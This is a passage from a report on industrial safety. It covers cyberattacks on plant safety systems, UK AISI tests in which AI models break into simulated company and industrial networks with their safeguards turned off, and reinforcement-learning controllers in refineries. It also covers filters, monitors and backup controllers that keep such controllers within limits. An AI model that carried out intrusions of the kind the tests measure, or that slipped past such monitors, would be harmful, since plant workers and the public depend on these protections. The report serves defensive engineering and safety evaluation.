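| How often it happens | Once in 10 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| Operator fails to respond to the alarm | 1 in 10 | Certain |
| Safety instrumented system fails | 1 in 100 | Certain |
| Relief valve fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Accident | Once in 1,000,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |

The attack is a hundred times rarer than the accidental surge but causes ten times as many accidents. The operator's layer of protection fails too, because the alarms and screens get their data from systems the intruder controls. The relief valve protects fully only if it can release the whole surge, and an intruder who understands the plant could cause one too large for it. An attack on both the control system and the safety controllers is realistic, since the Treasury says Gladkikh also sought to disrupt the plant's distributed control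 system.

The 1,000-year figure is the least reliable number in the table. Engineers can count how often a valve sticks, but an attack depends on someone's intentions, and there have been too few attacks to calculate a rate. A company therefore learns more by checking whether an intruder could reach both systems than by estimating how often one will try.

A network diagram usually shows the control system and the safety instrumented system in separate boxes, but the two may be connected in ways it doesn't show. Staff have good reasons to join them. Operators want to see the state of the trips on their ordinary screens, maintenance planners want the data in the office, and an engineer may use one laptop for both systems. At the Saudi plant, the intruders got from the office network to the safety controllers, so a path existed whatever the diagram showed. At Buncefield, the gauge and the overfill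 switch had a contractor in common. Control and safety systems may similarly share a cable, a password or a laptop. Someone has to look for these links by tracing the cables and trying to connect, and repeat the search after every change.

### Keeping the safety program out of reach

As a first defence, the FBI recommends putting the safety system on an isolated network, with engineering computers that never connect to any other network. Isolation is rarely complete because people still have to carry files in, so the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises companies to scan every USB drive and to clean laptops from other networks before connecting them to the safety network.

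Operators also need to see what the safety system is doing, and a one-way gateway allows this by letting data out and nothing in. In a common design, a light source sits at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, so no software error can reverse the flow. Reset and bypass commands can't use the link either, so somebody has to walk to a panel. This is a minor inconvenience in a staffed refinery but a considerable drawback on a platform with nobody on board.

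The safety controllers in the Saudi attack had a key switch with one position that allows engineers to change the program. Both agencies want an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the key is in that position, and the Canadian alert also recommends that staff remove the key and lock it away. The alarm matters because the plant runs normally even if an engineer forgets to turn the key back, so nothing in the process would reveal the mistake, just as nothing revealed the missing padlock on the Buncefield switch. The switch also gives stronger protection if it physically blocks program changes than if software reads its position and allows or blocks changes accordingly.

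Mechanical devices such as relief valves and bursting discs, which are thin plates that break at a set pressure, have no program to alter. But each responds to one quantity at one limit, and neither would stop a tank from overflowing or a valve from sending fluid to the wrong vessel. For each hazard, designers can ask which protections would still work if an intruder controlled every computer on the site. If none would, a mechanical device or a trip built from simple relays is probably worth its cost.

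An intruder who fails to disable a safety system may still be able to trigger it. In most process plants, a malicious trip costs money and brings the usual risks of a restart. On a floating rig, it could disconnect the riser at a dangerous moment, so the disconnect system needs as much protection against false commands as against being disabled.

### Government guidance on AI in plants

Machine-learning software needs data from the plant, and some of this software also sends commands back. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary guidance on the connections this creates. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Its four principles are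 to understand AI, consider whether a plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. BP contributed to the text.

The agencies' most useful advice is to prefer systems in which the plant sends data out and the AI software has no standing access to the plant's network. For example, a program that predicts pump failures can work on a copy of the readings outside that network. An intruder who takes over the program can then give the maintenance team bad advice but cannot move a valve.

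For software that influences control, the agencies advise companies to limit what it can do without a person involved, and to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual operation. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible but false information. They also concede that when software is in active control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it, so human oversight is a weak safeguard against fast-moving problems.

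Equipment suppliers can add connections that the plant's operator never asked for. Some devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet to work. The agencies tell buyers to ask whether the device can run on site without the internet, and to keep the right to turn the AI features off.

The agencies also suggest that, as companies gain experience, software safety thresholds can shift from set points to anomaly detection, in which a program looks for unusual patterns. That makes sense for early warnings but would be a poor replacement for a trip. A technician can test a limit of 80 bar with a pump and a gauge, but nobody can list every condition that a learned detector would accept as normal.

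### Robots and control from shore

Staff send a robot missions and sometimes take control of it using its camera, so its connection must work in both directions and a one-way gateway can't carry all its traffic. Companies can instead put robots on a separate wireless network with no route to the control or safety systems. If a robot needs a signal from the fixed gas detectors so that it can move out of an escape route, the signal can travel over a one-way link, so that an intruder who takes over the robot can't silence the detectors.

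The robot's data also needs protection. CISA and its partners count network diagrams and equipment inventories among the information most valuable to attackers, and a robot's three-dimensional map, with photographs of gauges and valve tags, contains much of the same information. A robot with an arm poses a greater risk because an intruder could use it to open valves. The pressure interlock that keeps the arm from opening the wrong valve by mistake would also stop a malicious command, provided the intruder cannot reach the interlock through the robot's network.

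Working from shore has a similar weakness. Someone who stole the login that ExRobotics staff used to program a platform's robot from their office would have had much the same access. If the platform's shutdown system accepts no commands from that connection, the thief can disrupt inspections and perhaps production, but the automatic shutdown still works.

### What AI changes for attackers

Most attacks on industrial plants do little physical harm because the attackers don't understand the machinery. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an attack on a food plant in which the intruder locked the operators out by changing a controller's password, which took no knowledge of how the plant worked. Triton required such knowledge because its makers wrote it for one model of safety controller. AI tools may now supply some of the knowledge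 attackers lack.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its latest tests of AI models as cyberattackers on 1 December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the two models took over a simulated company network in all 23 runs that finished. The median cost of a successful run with the newer model was $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits of the test. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no security staff were there to respond, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was small and represented a company's offices and research department, so the result is not direct evidence about safety controllers.

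Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the tests did not prove that AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

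An earlier AISI test, Cooling Tower, more closely resembles a plant because it simulates an industrial control system. The attack takes seven steps, according to *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it, although AISI noted that the model got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that by May a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's simulations at that time had no active defenders.

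The Triton attackers had to cross the office network and the control network before they reached the safety controllers. The tests are good evidence that AI makes the first part of that route much easier, and Cooling Tower suggests that AI can go further. The tests don't show whether a model could learn a real refinery well enough to cause a dangerous upset and hide it from the operators. Waiting for proof would be unwise, because the physical defences take years to install and are equally useful against human intruders. Better attack software also doesn't weaken defences such as an outbound-only network link or a controller key kept in a locked drawer.

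The NCSC's advice to fix weaknesses within hours is hard to apply to safety controllers, because engineers have to test the whole safety function after any change. Schneider Electric released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018, ten months after the second shutdown, and the FBI reported in 2022 that older versions were still in use. The NCSC advises taking equipment offline if nobody can update or monitor it, and many plants have such equipment. In its annual report, the NCSC describes old systems in the energy sector that were never meant to connect to the internet, and warns of repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

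Defenders can use the same tools. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, which saved them a great deal of time. An oil company could do the same on a replica of its own networks to look for forgotten links to the safety system. Searching a live plant could trigger a shutdown, so engineers would have to confirm each suspected link by hand.

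## Learning controllers at ENEOS Materials and Aramco's Fadhili plant

CISA and its partners want companies to limit AI software that can send commands to a plant. Software that learned by trial and error already sets valves in at least two hydrocarbon plants. One is the ENEOS Materials plant at Yokkaichi, Japan, which makes butadiene, a flammable gas used in synthetic rubber. The other is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Both use an algorithm supplied by Yokogawa.

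### Control by reward

Most automatic valves use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a formula that moves the valve according to the gap between the measurement and the target, the gap added up over time, and how fast the gap is changing. Advanced process control (APC) uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond, and sets the targets for the PID loops. Engineers choose both the formula and the model.

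Reinforcement learning lets software work out its own rule for making decisions, called a policy. *PC-Gym* (2024), which presents a collection of simulated plants for testing such software, describes a cycle in which the controller observes the state of the process and makes a control decision. The process then moves to a new state, and the controller receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, the software shifts its policy towards decisions that bring higher rewards.

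A valve movement may take minutes to have its full effect, so the software does not simply pick the action with the best immediate reward. It tries to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts about a third as much as one now.

### What the algorithm learned on three water tanks

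Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the plants' algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. The companies have not published the reward formula for either plant. The clearest published example is *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020), in which the parent algorithm, KDPP, controlled three real water tanks arranged one above another. A pump lifted water to the top tank, and the water ran down through the other two. The task was to keep the bottom tank 30 percent full by moving one valve on the pipe to the top tank.

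Every two seconds, the software read six values: the three levels, two flows and the valve's position. It then chose one of five actions, which were to leave the valve alone or to open or close it by 1 or 3 percentage points. The reward was

0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

The software received 3 points when the bottom tank was at exactly 30 percent, 2 points at 20 percent, and none when it was empty. Each trial began with the bottom tank empty and lasted 200 steps, or just under seven minutes. The software updated its policy after each trial and completed 30 trials in about four hours.

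The trained controller brought the level to its target in 82 seconds, compared with 208 for a PID controller. It was less accurate afterward, holding an average of 31.36 percent while the PID controller held 29.96. The researchers had tuned the PID controller with a 1942 method that often makes it overshoot, and more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap. In another version of the experiment, the software read the sensors once per step instead of four times, and the level never settled reliably.

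The reward formula also shows a weakness of the method. A full tank scores −4, which is 7 points below the target level, so the controller treats two seconds with a full tank as no worse than 14 seconds at 20 percent. This hardly matters with water, but it would be a bad trade with petrol. A larger penalty would discourage overflows but not rule them out, because enough small gains can outweigh any finite penalty. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints, limits that a controller must never cross, a major remaining challenge in process control. Researchers are testing mathematical filters that block unsafe commands, but at Yokkaichi the limits came from ordinary rules outside the learned policy.

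### Why it needs few trials

Reinforcement learning often needs far more trials than a real plant could tolerate. KDPP saves trials mainly by changing its policy cautiously. It measures how far a new policy would move from the current one, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and keeps the change small. In a simplified form, the update is

new probability of an action ∝ old probability × e^(ηA)

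Here A is how much better the action seemed than the policy's usual choice, and η sets the size of the change.

Suppose the software is equally likely to open or close a valve, and a short trial gives opening an advantage of 1 and closing 0. Software that relied entirely on the trial would then always open the valve. With η at 0.5, the probability of opening rises only to 62 percent. If the next trial gives closing the same advantage, the probability returns to 50 percent, so one misleading trial does little damage.

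The "kernel" in FKDPP is a measure of similarity, which the software uses to estimate the value of a new situation from similar ones it has already encountered. "Factorial" means that the choice of actions is split into parts. Ten valves with five settings each give 9,765,625 combinations, but scoring each valve separately leaves 50 settings to score. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of a close relative of FKDPP on a simulated chemical plant. The method learned a stable policy, made more product and performed about as well as an advanced model-based controller.

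Yokogawa says that FKDPP needs about 30 trials for a plant as well. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, explains in Hydrocarbon Processing's *AI's use in chemical plant operations* that the company built its knowledge of plant control into the algorithm, which greatly reduces the calculations. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute, who helped develop the algorithm, said in a Yokogawa release (2023) that the smaller number of trials had made a commercial product possible.

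The figure of 30 leaves out most of the work, because engineers first have to build a simulator and choose the algorithm's settings. Choosing settings was hard enough that Zhu, Takami and colleagues developed a version of the algorithm that tolerates poor ones, which they describe in *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (2022). Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a consultant at Yokogawa, says in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that a typical project takes one to two years.

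### From the simulator to the valves at Yokkaichi

The Yokkaichi column separates butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. It is heated by steam and by waste heat from other processes. Using more waste heat saves steam, but the supply of waste heat varies, and rain or a sudden change in air temperature can disturb the column. If the liquid level moves too far, the quality of the butadiene suffers. The plant had failed to automate the two valves involved using its control system and advanced process control (APC), so operators adjusted them about every 15 minutes.

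Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, described the project at Yokogawa's 2026 users' conference. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports that the company chose a task that still needed frequent manual work and left alone the PID and APC loops that already worked well. The choice was also sensible for safety, because people who could manage the level with an adjustment every 15 minutes would usually have time to notice a mistake.

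The companies began the project in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. They handed over control in four stages.

1. Yokogawa built a simulated copy of the column, and FKDPP learned on it. Its mistakes at this stage had no effect on the plant.
2. Engineers compared the resulting policy with past and live plant data. They checked whether it stayed stable, what it did when problems had occurred, and whether experienced operators agreed with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.
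3. For six months, operators reviewed the software's recommended valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
4. In January 2022 the software began to set the valves itself.

A 2021 document from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) describes the system at the advisory stage. Its inputs included the feed to the column, its temperature and the amounts of product. The engineers tested it on a year of real plant data. Its goals were to keep the level steady, maintain good quality and use as much waste heat as possible, but the weight of each goal is not public. Matsubara has said that reward design is the key to the method.

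The third stage was probably the most valuable, because it exposed the software to real weather and real sensors while a person could still reject each setting. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, six months would give operators about 17,500 to judge. But when operators reject a bad recommendation, the column never reaches the conditions it would have caused, so this stage could not show how the software recovers from its own mistakes. The software also still surprised operators after the handover. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, several of them phoned a colleague during the first weeks of direct control to ask whether they could stop the software, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

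### The results

The first test of direct control ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the controller ran continuously for 35 days (840 hours), that staff monitored it but never took over manually, and that all the product met its specification. The companies had set a minimum of 30 days, and the test ended when the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance.

For about five weeks, the software did work that had required an operator every 15 minutes. This is a stronger result than its perfect quality record. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the column already met its specification most of the time under manual control, apart from occasional brief upsets.

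The trial resumed after the maintenance and continued for almost a year. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the seasons, and the feed also changed. The level stayed within about 5 percent of its target, and the operators would like to reduce that to 2 percent. In March 2023, ENEOS Materials formally adopted the software for routine use. According to Sakura, by 2026 it had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems caused by the model.

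The most quoted result is a cut of about 40 percent in steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions. According to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023), the cut is relative to the steam that the plant had used to maintain the liquid level under manual control, so it does not apply to all of the plant's steam. If the steam used for level control were a fifth of the plant's total, the plant would use 8 percent less steam overall.

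The companies' accounts differ on whether the model changed after the maintenance shutdown. The 2023 release says the same model stayed in use after modifications to the plant during the shutdown, which Matsubara took as a sign of robustness. Yokogawa's later account says a new, more stable version started up in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both could be true if there was a second shutdown within the year. Otherwise, the engineers had changed the model, and the claim of robustness loses much of its support.

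The software does not appear to keep learning while it controls the column. Engineers train a new version separately and can return to the old one if the new one performs poorly. This is safer than letting the software learn by trial and error on a live plant, and the policy that runs is the one they tested.

All of these figures come from the companies that sell or use the software, and no outside body seems to have published a check of them.

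### The boundaries around the software

Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The barrier closest to the software is a set of fixed rules that limit which valve settings it can choose. In a hypothetical case where the rules keep a steam valve between 30 and 60 percent open, a faulty command for 95 percent would become 60. But leaving the valve at 60 percent for hours may also do harm, so a fixed range is better at stopping sudden errors than slow ones.

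Gopalakrishnan describes a small program that exchanges data with the control system through OPC, a standard industrial interface. The limits should be outside this program, either in the control system or in separate equipment that the program cannot change, because an intruder who took over the program could otherwise remove them.

The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. The operators at Yokkaichi say their plant also has a safety instrumented system, but the companies have not published which sensors these protections share with the software. If the protections and the software use the same level gauge, one stuck gauge could give them all a false reading, as at Buncefield.

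Operators can also stop the software and go back to normal operation, and the companies planned in advance how to respond if it malfunctioned. The phone calls suggest that some operators at first wanted permission before using the stop. That did no harm in a slow process, but a company would want to break the habit before letting software control a faster one.

Stopping the software also means people have to set the two valves again. In 2022 they had been doing this every day, but after four years some of them may have had little practice and newer staff none. Drillers on Askepott described this kind of skill loss. The published accounts don't mention regular practice in manual control, and a scheduled day without the software every month or so would be a simple precaution.

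In a layer of protection analysis, the learning control software belongs with the control system as one possible cause of an upset, so it cannot count as a protection layer.

### Several controllers at Fadhili

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several FKDPP controllers were running the acid gas removal unit at Fadhili. Natural gas often contains carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous. In such a unit, the gas rises through a column while a liquid containing amine flows down and absorbs both. Steam then heats the liquid in a second column to drive off the two gases, and pumps return the amine to the first column.

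Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator, assessed them and connected them to the plant's control system, whose existing safety functions stayed in place. It introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process. The announcement does not mention a period in which operators entered the software's advice by hand, as they had for six months at Yokkaichi.

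| | Yokkaichi | Fadhili |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Level and heating of one distillation column | Removal of acid gases from natural gas |
| Controllers | One, setting two valves | Several, working together |
| Direct control | From January 2022 | Announced October 2025 |
| Reported savings | About 40% of the steam used to hold the level | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of power |
| State of the evidence | Company figures after a year-long trial and four years of use | Initial company figures |

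A detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025. By early December 2026 there seemed to be no published result, so the savings remain preliminary. The release also does not give the period or operating conditions for the comparison.

Yokogawa calls the controllers "agents", the usual term in reinforcement learning for software that chooses actions. They are not language models. Using several controllers adds a risk, because their combined energy savings may be harmful even if each is harmless alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that the treated gas contains 2.5 parts per million of hydrogen sulphide and the limit is 4. One controller saves power by pumping less amine, which adds 1 part per million. Another saves steam, which leaves the amine less clean and adds 1 more. Either change alone would keep the gas within the limit, but together they raise it to 4.5.

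Yokogawa says the controllers are coordinated, which should prevent such conflicts, but it doesn't explain how the coordination works. A separate gas analyser that stops both changes at, say, 3.5 parts per million would protect the gas even if that coordination failed. Reviewing each controller separately would probably miss the problem, so engineers would have to test every combination the plant may use, including those with one controller switched off for maintenance while the others keep running.

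### Learning controllers in refineries

ENEOS Corporation, a sister company of ENEOS Materials, developed a different system with the software firm Preferred Networks. It has run a butadiene extraction unit at ENEOS Corporation's Kawasaki refinery since January 2023. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) says the system is more economical and efficient than manual operation.

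ENEOS (2024) announced that in January 2024 the companies extended the approach to the refinery's atmospheric distillation unit, which makes the first separation of crude oil. Controlling this unit is a much larger task than controlling the Yokkaichi column. The unit has 930 sensors and 24 key operating factors, according to ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation of crude oil* (2024) reports that the software adjusts 13 valves at the same time.

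The FDMA document also describes an early version of this system. It used supervised learning: from past records, it learned how the plant's readings relate to later results, such as product properties, and it chose settings based on those predictions. The design included a warning for when the plant moved outside the range of the training data, and the developers aimed to keep down the share of cases in which the software wrongly classified conditions as familiar. The warning is useful because a learned policy is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Operators still need a planned response to it, since an operator who suddenly has to manage 13 valves is in much the same position as a driller when automation hands back control.

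No public report seems to describe an accident or dangerous upset caused by a learning controller in a refinery or gas plant. But there are still few such controllers, and companies have more reason to announce successes than projects they dropped.

### How much four quiet years can prove

The record at Yokkaichi is good evidence that the software can do a narrow, slow task under ordinary conditions in all seasons, but much weaker evidence about rare failures. If dangerous failures happen at random at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in a time T is e^(−λT). That chance is 5 percent when λ is about 3/T, so a failure-free record of length T leaves failure rates up to about 3/T plausible.

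| Record without a failure | Hours | Failures could still be as frequent as |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 840 | One in 12 days |
| One year | 8,760 | One in 4 months |
| Four years | 35,000 | One in 16 months |
| Needed to support HSE's limit for an ordinary control system | 300,000 | One in 11 years |

The last row corresponds to 34 years of operation. The actual failure rate may be far lower than the table allows, but the operating record alone cannot show it. A conventional controller on a single column would need just as long to demonstrate the same rate, although engineers can read its formula, and thousands of similar loops in other plants have built up a record. Each new version of a learned model also makes the hours collected by earlier versions weaker evidence of its reliability.

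The calculation treats failures as random, which suits a worn part better than a learned policy. A policy that responds badly to a certain condition will probably do so every time, so its failure rate depends on how often the plant enters that condition. A fault that occurs on average once in ten years has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in one year of test data, and about a 33 percent chance in four years of operation.

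Software trained on a simulator may never learn that a faulty sensor can keep reporting the same level while the true level rises, because a simulator's readings normally agree with one another. Engineers could add faults to the simulator, such as a frozen reading, a jammed valve or a loss of waste heat, and repeat them hundreds of times without risk to the plant. How well this training worked would depend on how accurately the simulator reproduced the column's behavior in abnormal conditions, for which there is usually the least data to check it against.

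Yokogawa's engineers checked what the policy would have done during past problems at the plant, but the company has not said which problems. It has also not published how often operators stopped the software after the first test, or how often the fixed limits overrode it. Weekly overrides would be a sign that the policy regularly tries to go too far, even if the column has never had an upset. The control system could log these events automatically, and a year of logs would be more informative than another year without an accident.

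## Simulated tests of limits on learning controllers

Engineers can jam a valve or falsify a gauge reading in a simulator as often as they like. Several researchers did this in 2026 to test how well different limits keep a learning controller inside a safe region. A limit can act while the controller learns, correct each of its commands, or hand control of the plant to a simpler controller.

### Penalties during training

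The easiest limit to add is a penalty in the reward. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) simulates a reactor whose controller loses 1,000 points if the reactor reaches a state representing thermal runaway, in which a reaction heats itself faster than the plant can cool it.

A penalty only discourages violations, as with the water tanks. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes limits that hold on average from limits that hold at every step. A controller that kept a vessel 1 bar below its pressure limit for nine days and 5 bar above it on the tenth would meet the limit on average. Process plants usually need limits that hold at every step, both during training and afterwards, and ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this in either period.

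Some methods raise the penalty automatically while the controller keeps breaking a limit. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares this with a hard override, which steps in when it predicts a violation one step ahead. On a simulated drone, the violation rate reached 35 percent with the penalty and stayed at zero with the override. A drone leaves much less time for correction than a distillation column, so the 35 percent figure is a poor guide to violation rates in plants. The override prevents violations by design, provided its predictions are right.

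### A filter on one tank

A safety filter sits between the learning controller and the valve. It makes the smallest change to each command that keeps the predicted state within limits. If the controller asks for u_L, the filter picks the command u that

minimises (u − u_L)², while every predicted state stays within its limits

A safety filter lets safe commands pass unchanged. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a filter that uses a statistical model of the process to check that the plant can stay safe at all future times, not only at the next step.

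A hypothetical tank has a floor area of 10 m², a level of 4.0 metres and a limit of 4.5 metres, and 1 m³ flows out every minute. The controller selects an inflow of 3 m³ a minute for five minutes, which would add a net 10 m³ and raise the level to 5.0 metres. The filter calculates that the tank has room for only 5 m³, so it limits the inflow to 2 m³ a minute.

A control barrier function replaces the forecast with a rule for each moment. It is a quantity h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter permits only commands for which

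dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The plant may approach the limit quickly from far away, but has to slow down as it gets closer. For the tank, h is 4.5 minus the level. With α at 0.2 per minute, the highest permitted inflow is 1 + 2h. That gives 2 m³ a minute at 4.0 metres, 1.5 at 4.25 and 1 at the limit, where inflow equals outflow.

Many safety filters solve a small optimisation problem for every command. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) derive a direct formula instead. This helps with machines that need commands very frequently, but the extra speed matters little for a storage tank.

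The filter's guarantee is only as good as its sensor and its model, as the same tank shows:

| Situation | Inflow (m³ a minute) | True level after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3 | 5.0 m |
| Filter, with correct sensor and model | 2 | 4.5 m |
| Filter, sensor reads 0.3 m too low | 2 | 4.8 m |
| Filter, outflow is really 0.6 m³ a minute | 2 | 4.7 m |
| Filter aims for 4.2 m, sensor reads 0.3 m too low | 1.4 | 4.5 m |

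In the third row the gauge shows 4.0 metres, but the true level is already 4.3. Recalculating the command every few seconds would slow the rise, but the level would still reach 4.8 metres with the bad sensor and 4.7 with the partly blocked outlet.

The last row shows the usual remedy, a margin for error. With the margin, the controller gets less than half the inflow it commanded, even on days when the sensor is accurate. The margin also covers only errors of the expected size. If the gauge sticks, as the one at Buncefield did, and keeps reading 4.0 metres, the filter allows the same inflow indefinitely. The tank then takes 12.5 minutes to pass its limit, compared with five without the margin, but it still overflows unless a separate switch stops the flow.

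A general difficulty for filters is that most plants do not measure everything a prediction needs. According to *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022), no one had previously proposed a predictive filter for systems whose full state is not measured.

Model errors can also leave a filter with no acceptable command. If the tank is already at 4.6 metres, every possible inflow breaks the limit in the next instant, so a filter that strictly enforces the limit cannot find a command. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second calculation that always has a solution and steers the plant back to where the original filter works. Engineers should check what any filter does when no command is acceptable, since some software might pass on the last command.

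A valid safety filter need not reduce performance. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), controllers trained on simulated navigation tasks behind a valid filter broke no limits and scored at least as well as unfiltered ones. An approximate filter only reduced the number of violations. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter never enforced the speed limit on two simulated running robots because its model was too inaccurate for it to activate. An inactive filter leaves commands unchanged, as does a working filter with nothing to correct, so a company has to test the filter with commands that it should change.

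### Handing over to a simpler controller

The third method replaces the learning controller instead of correcting it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this arrangement, known as Simplex, in which a monitor detects a coming safety violation and switches control to a backup that engineers have verified. The main controller can be a neural network or even a human pilot. The backup can be very simple. One system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground always performs the same roll and pull-up. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the backup only has to keep the system safe, not match the main controller's abilities.

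The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the tank's backup closes the inlet valve, which takes two minutes, and the inflow is 3 m³ a minute when the valve starts to close. The level rises another 13 centimetres before the inflow drops below the outflow. The monitor therefore has to switch by 4.36 metres, and a monitor relying on the faulty gauge would switch when the level was 30 centimetres above that.

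It is worth recording how often the backup takes over, because a plant could have an excellent safety record while its learning controller did almost nothing. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) reports results for a simulated pendulum at different stages of the controller's training. When the controller was poorly trained, the backup chose 56 percent of the actions under a permissive setting, and the pendulum reached its goal in 72 percent of runs. Under a cautious setting it reached the goal in every run, but only because the backup chose 99.5 percent of the actions.

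### When conditions change

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison of these methods on process plants. It tests controllers on a simulated paper machine with noisy sensors, delayed valves and drift, and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark since 1993. The chemical plant has 21 kinds of disturbance, along with noise and sticking valves.

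Jang and colleagues scored each controller on how often it broke limits, how bad its worst cases were and how quickly it recovered. They counted a controller as unsafe if its score fell too low in more than 5 percent of the test conditions, so a controller could occasionally break a limit and still count as safe. Before a trained controller is used, their method searches for the conditions in which it starts to fail, estimates the risk cautiously, and then approves the controller, rejects it or abstains. If the method abstains, a conventional controller runs the plant.

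| Method | Approved controllers that proved unsafe | Controllers that got a clear decision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 29.4% | 97.2% |
| PID control | 22.3% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with an adjusted penalty | 14.2% | 91.6% |
| Cautious model-based control | 11.2% | 71.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a learned recovery policy | 10.6% | 85.2% |
| Jang and colleagues' method | 4.4% | 88.6% |

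Adding a penalty halved the unsafe share compared with plain reinforcement learning, and the option to abstain reduced it much further. Without that option, the unsafe share for the method of Jang and colleagues rose from 4.4 to 16.4 percent. The conventional controllers also did badly, including the cautious model-based one that the method falls back on. By this measure the backup is unsafe about one time in nine, so a real plant would still need its trips and relief valves.

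The figures also depend on the plant behaving as expected. When conditions differed from those specified by 10 percent, the unsafe share rose from 4.4 to 7.2 percent. At 30 percent, it reached 19.4 percent, well above the cautious conventional controller's rate under the original conditions. Repeating the calibration with recent data reduced the unsafe share to 9.2 percent. An old approval can therefore be worse than none, and a changed feedstock or a new heat exchanger should trigger a fresh one. The backup had to run in about 11 percent of episodes, which is a moderate drawback.

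### Language models as operators

In these experiments, language-model agents work one level above the ordinary control system, which continues to move the valves. The agents read alarms and trends, then change targets, start a spare pump or reduce the feed, as an operator would.

In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Khalid Alhazmi (2026) of the Saudi chemical company SABIC tested four configurations of three large reasoning models on the Tennessee Eastman process. The models could only change targets within set ranges, switch on protective functions that engineers had already built, run approved procedures, shut the plant down or do nothing. They could not move valves directly. A program checked every proposal against fixed limits and, for the larger changes, simulated the next six hours.

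The trial had 13 situations, each run three times with different measurement noise. Basic control kept the plant within its limits in 24 of the 39 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 at its higher reasoning setting kept it within limits in all 39, as did DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at about 7 cents a run. Across all four configurations, 3 of 156 runs ended in a trip.

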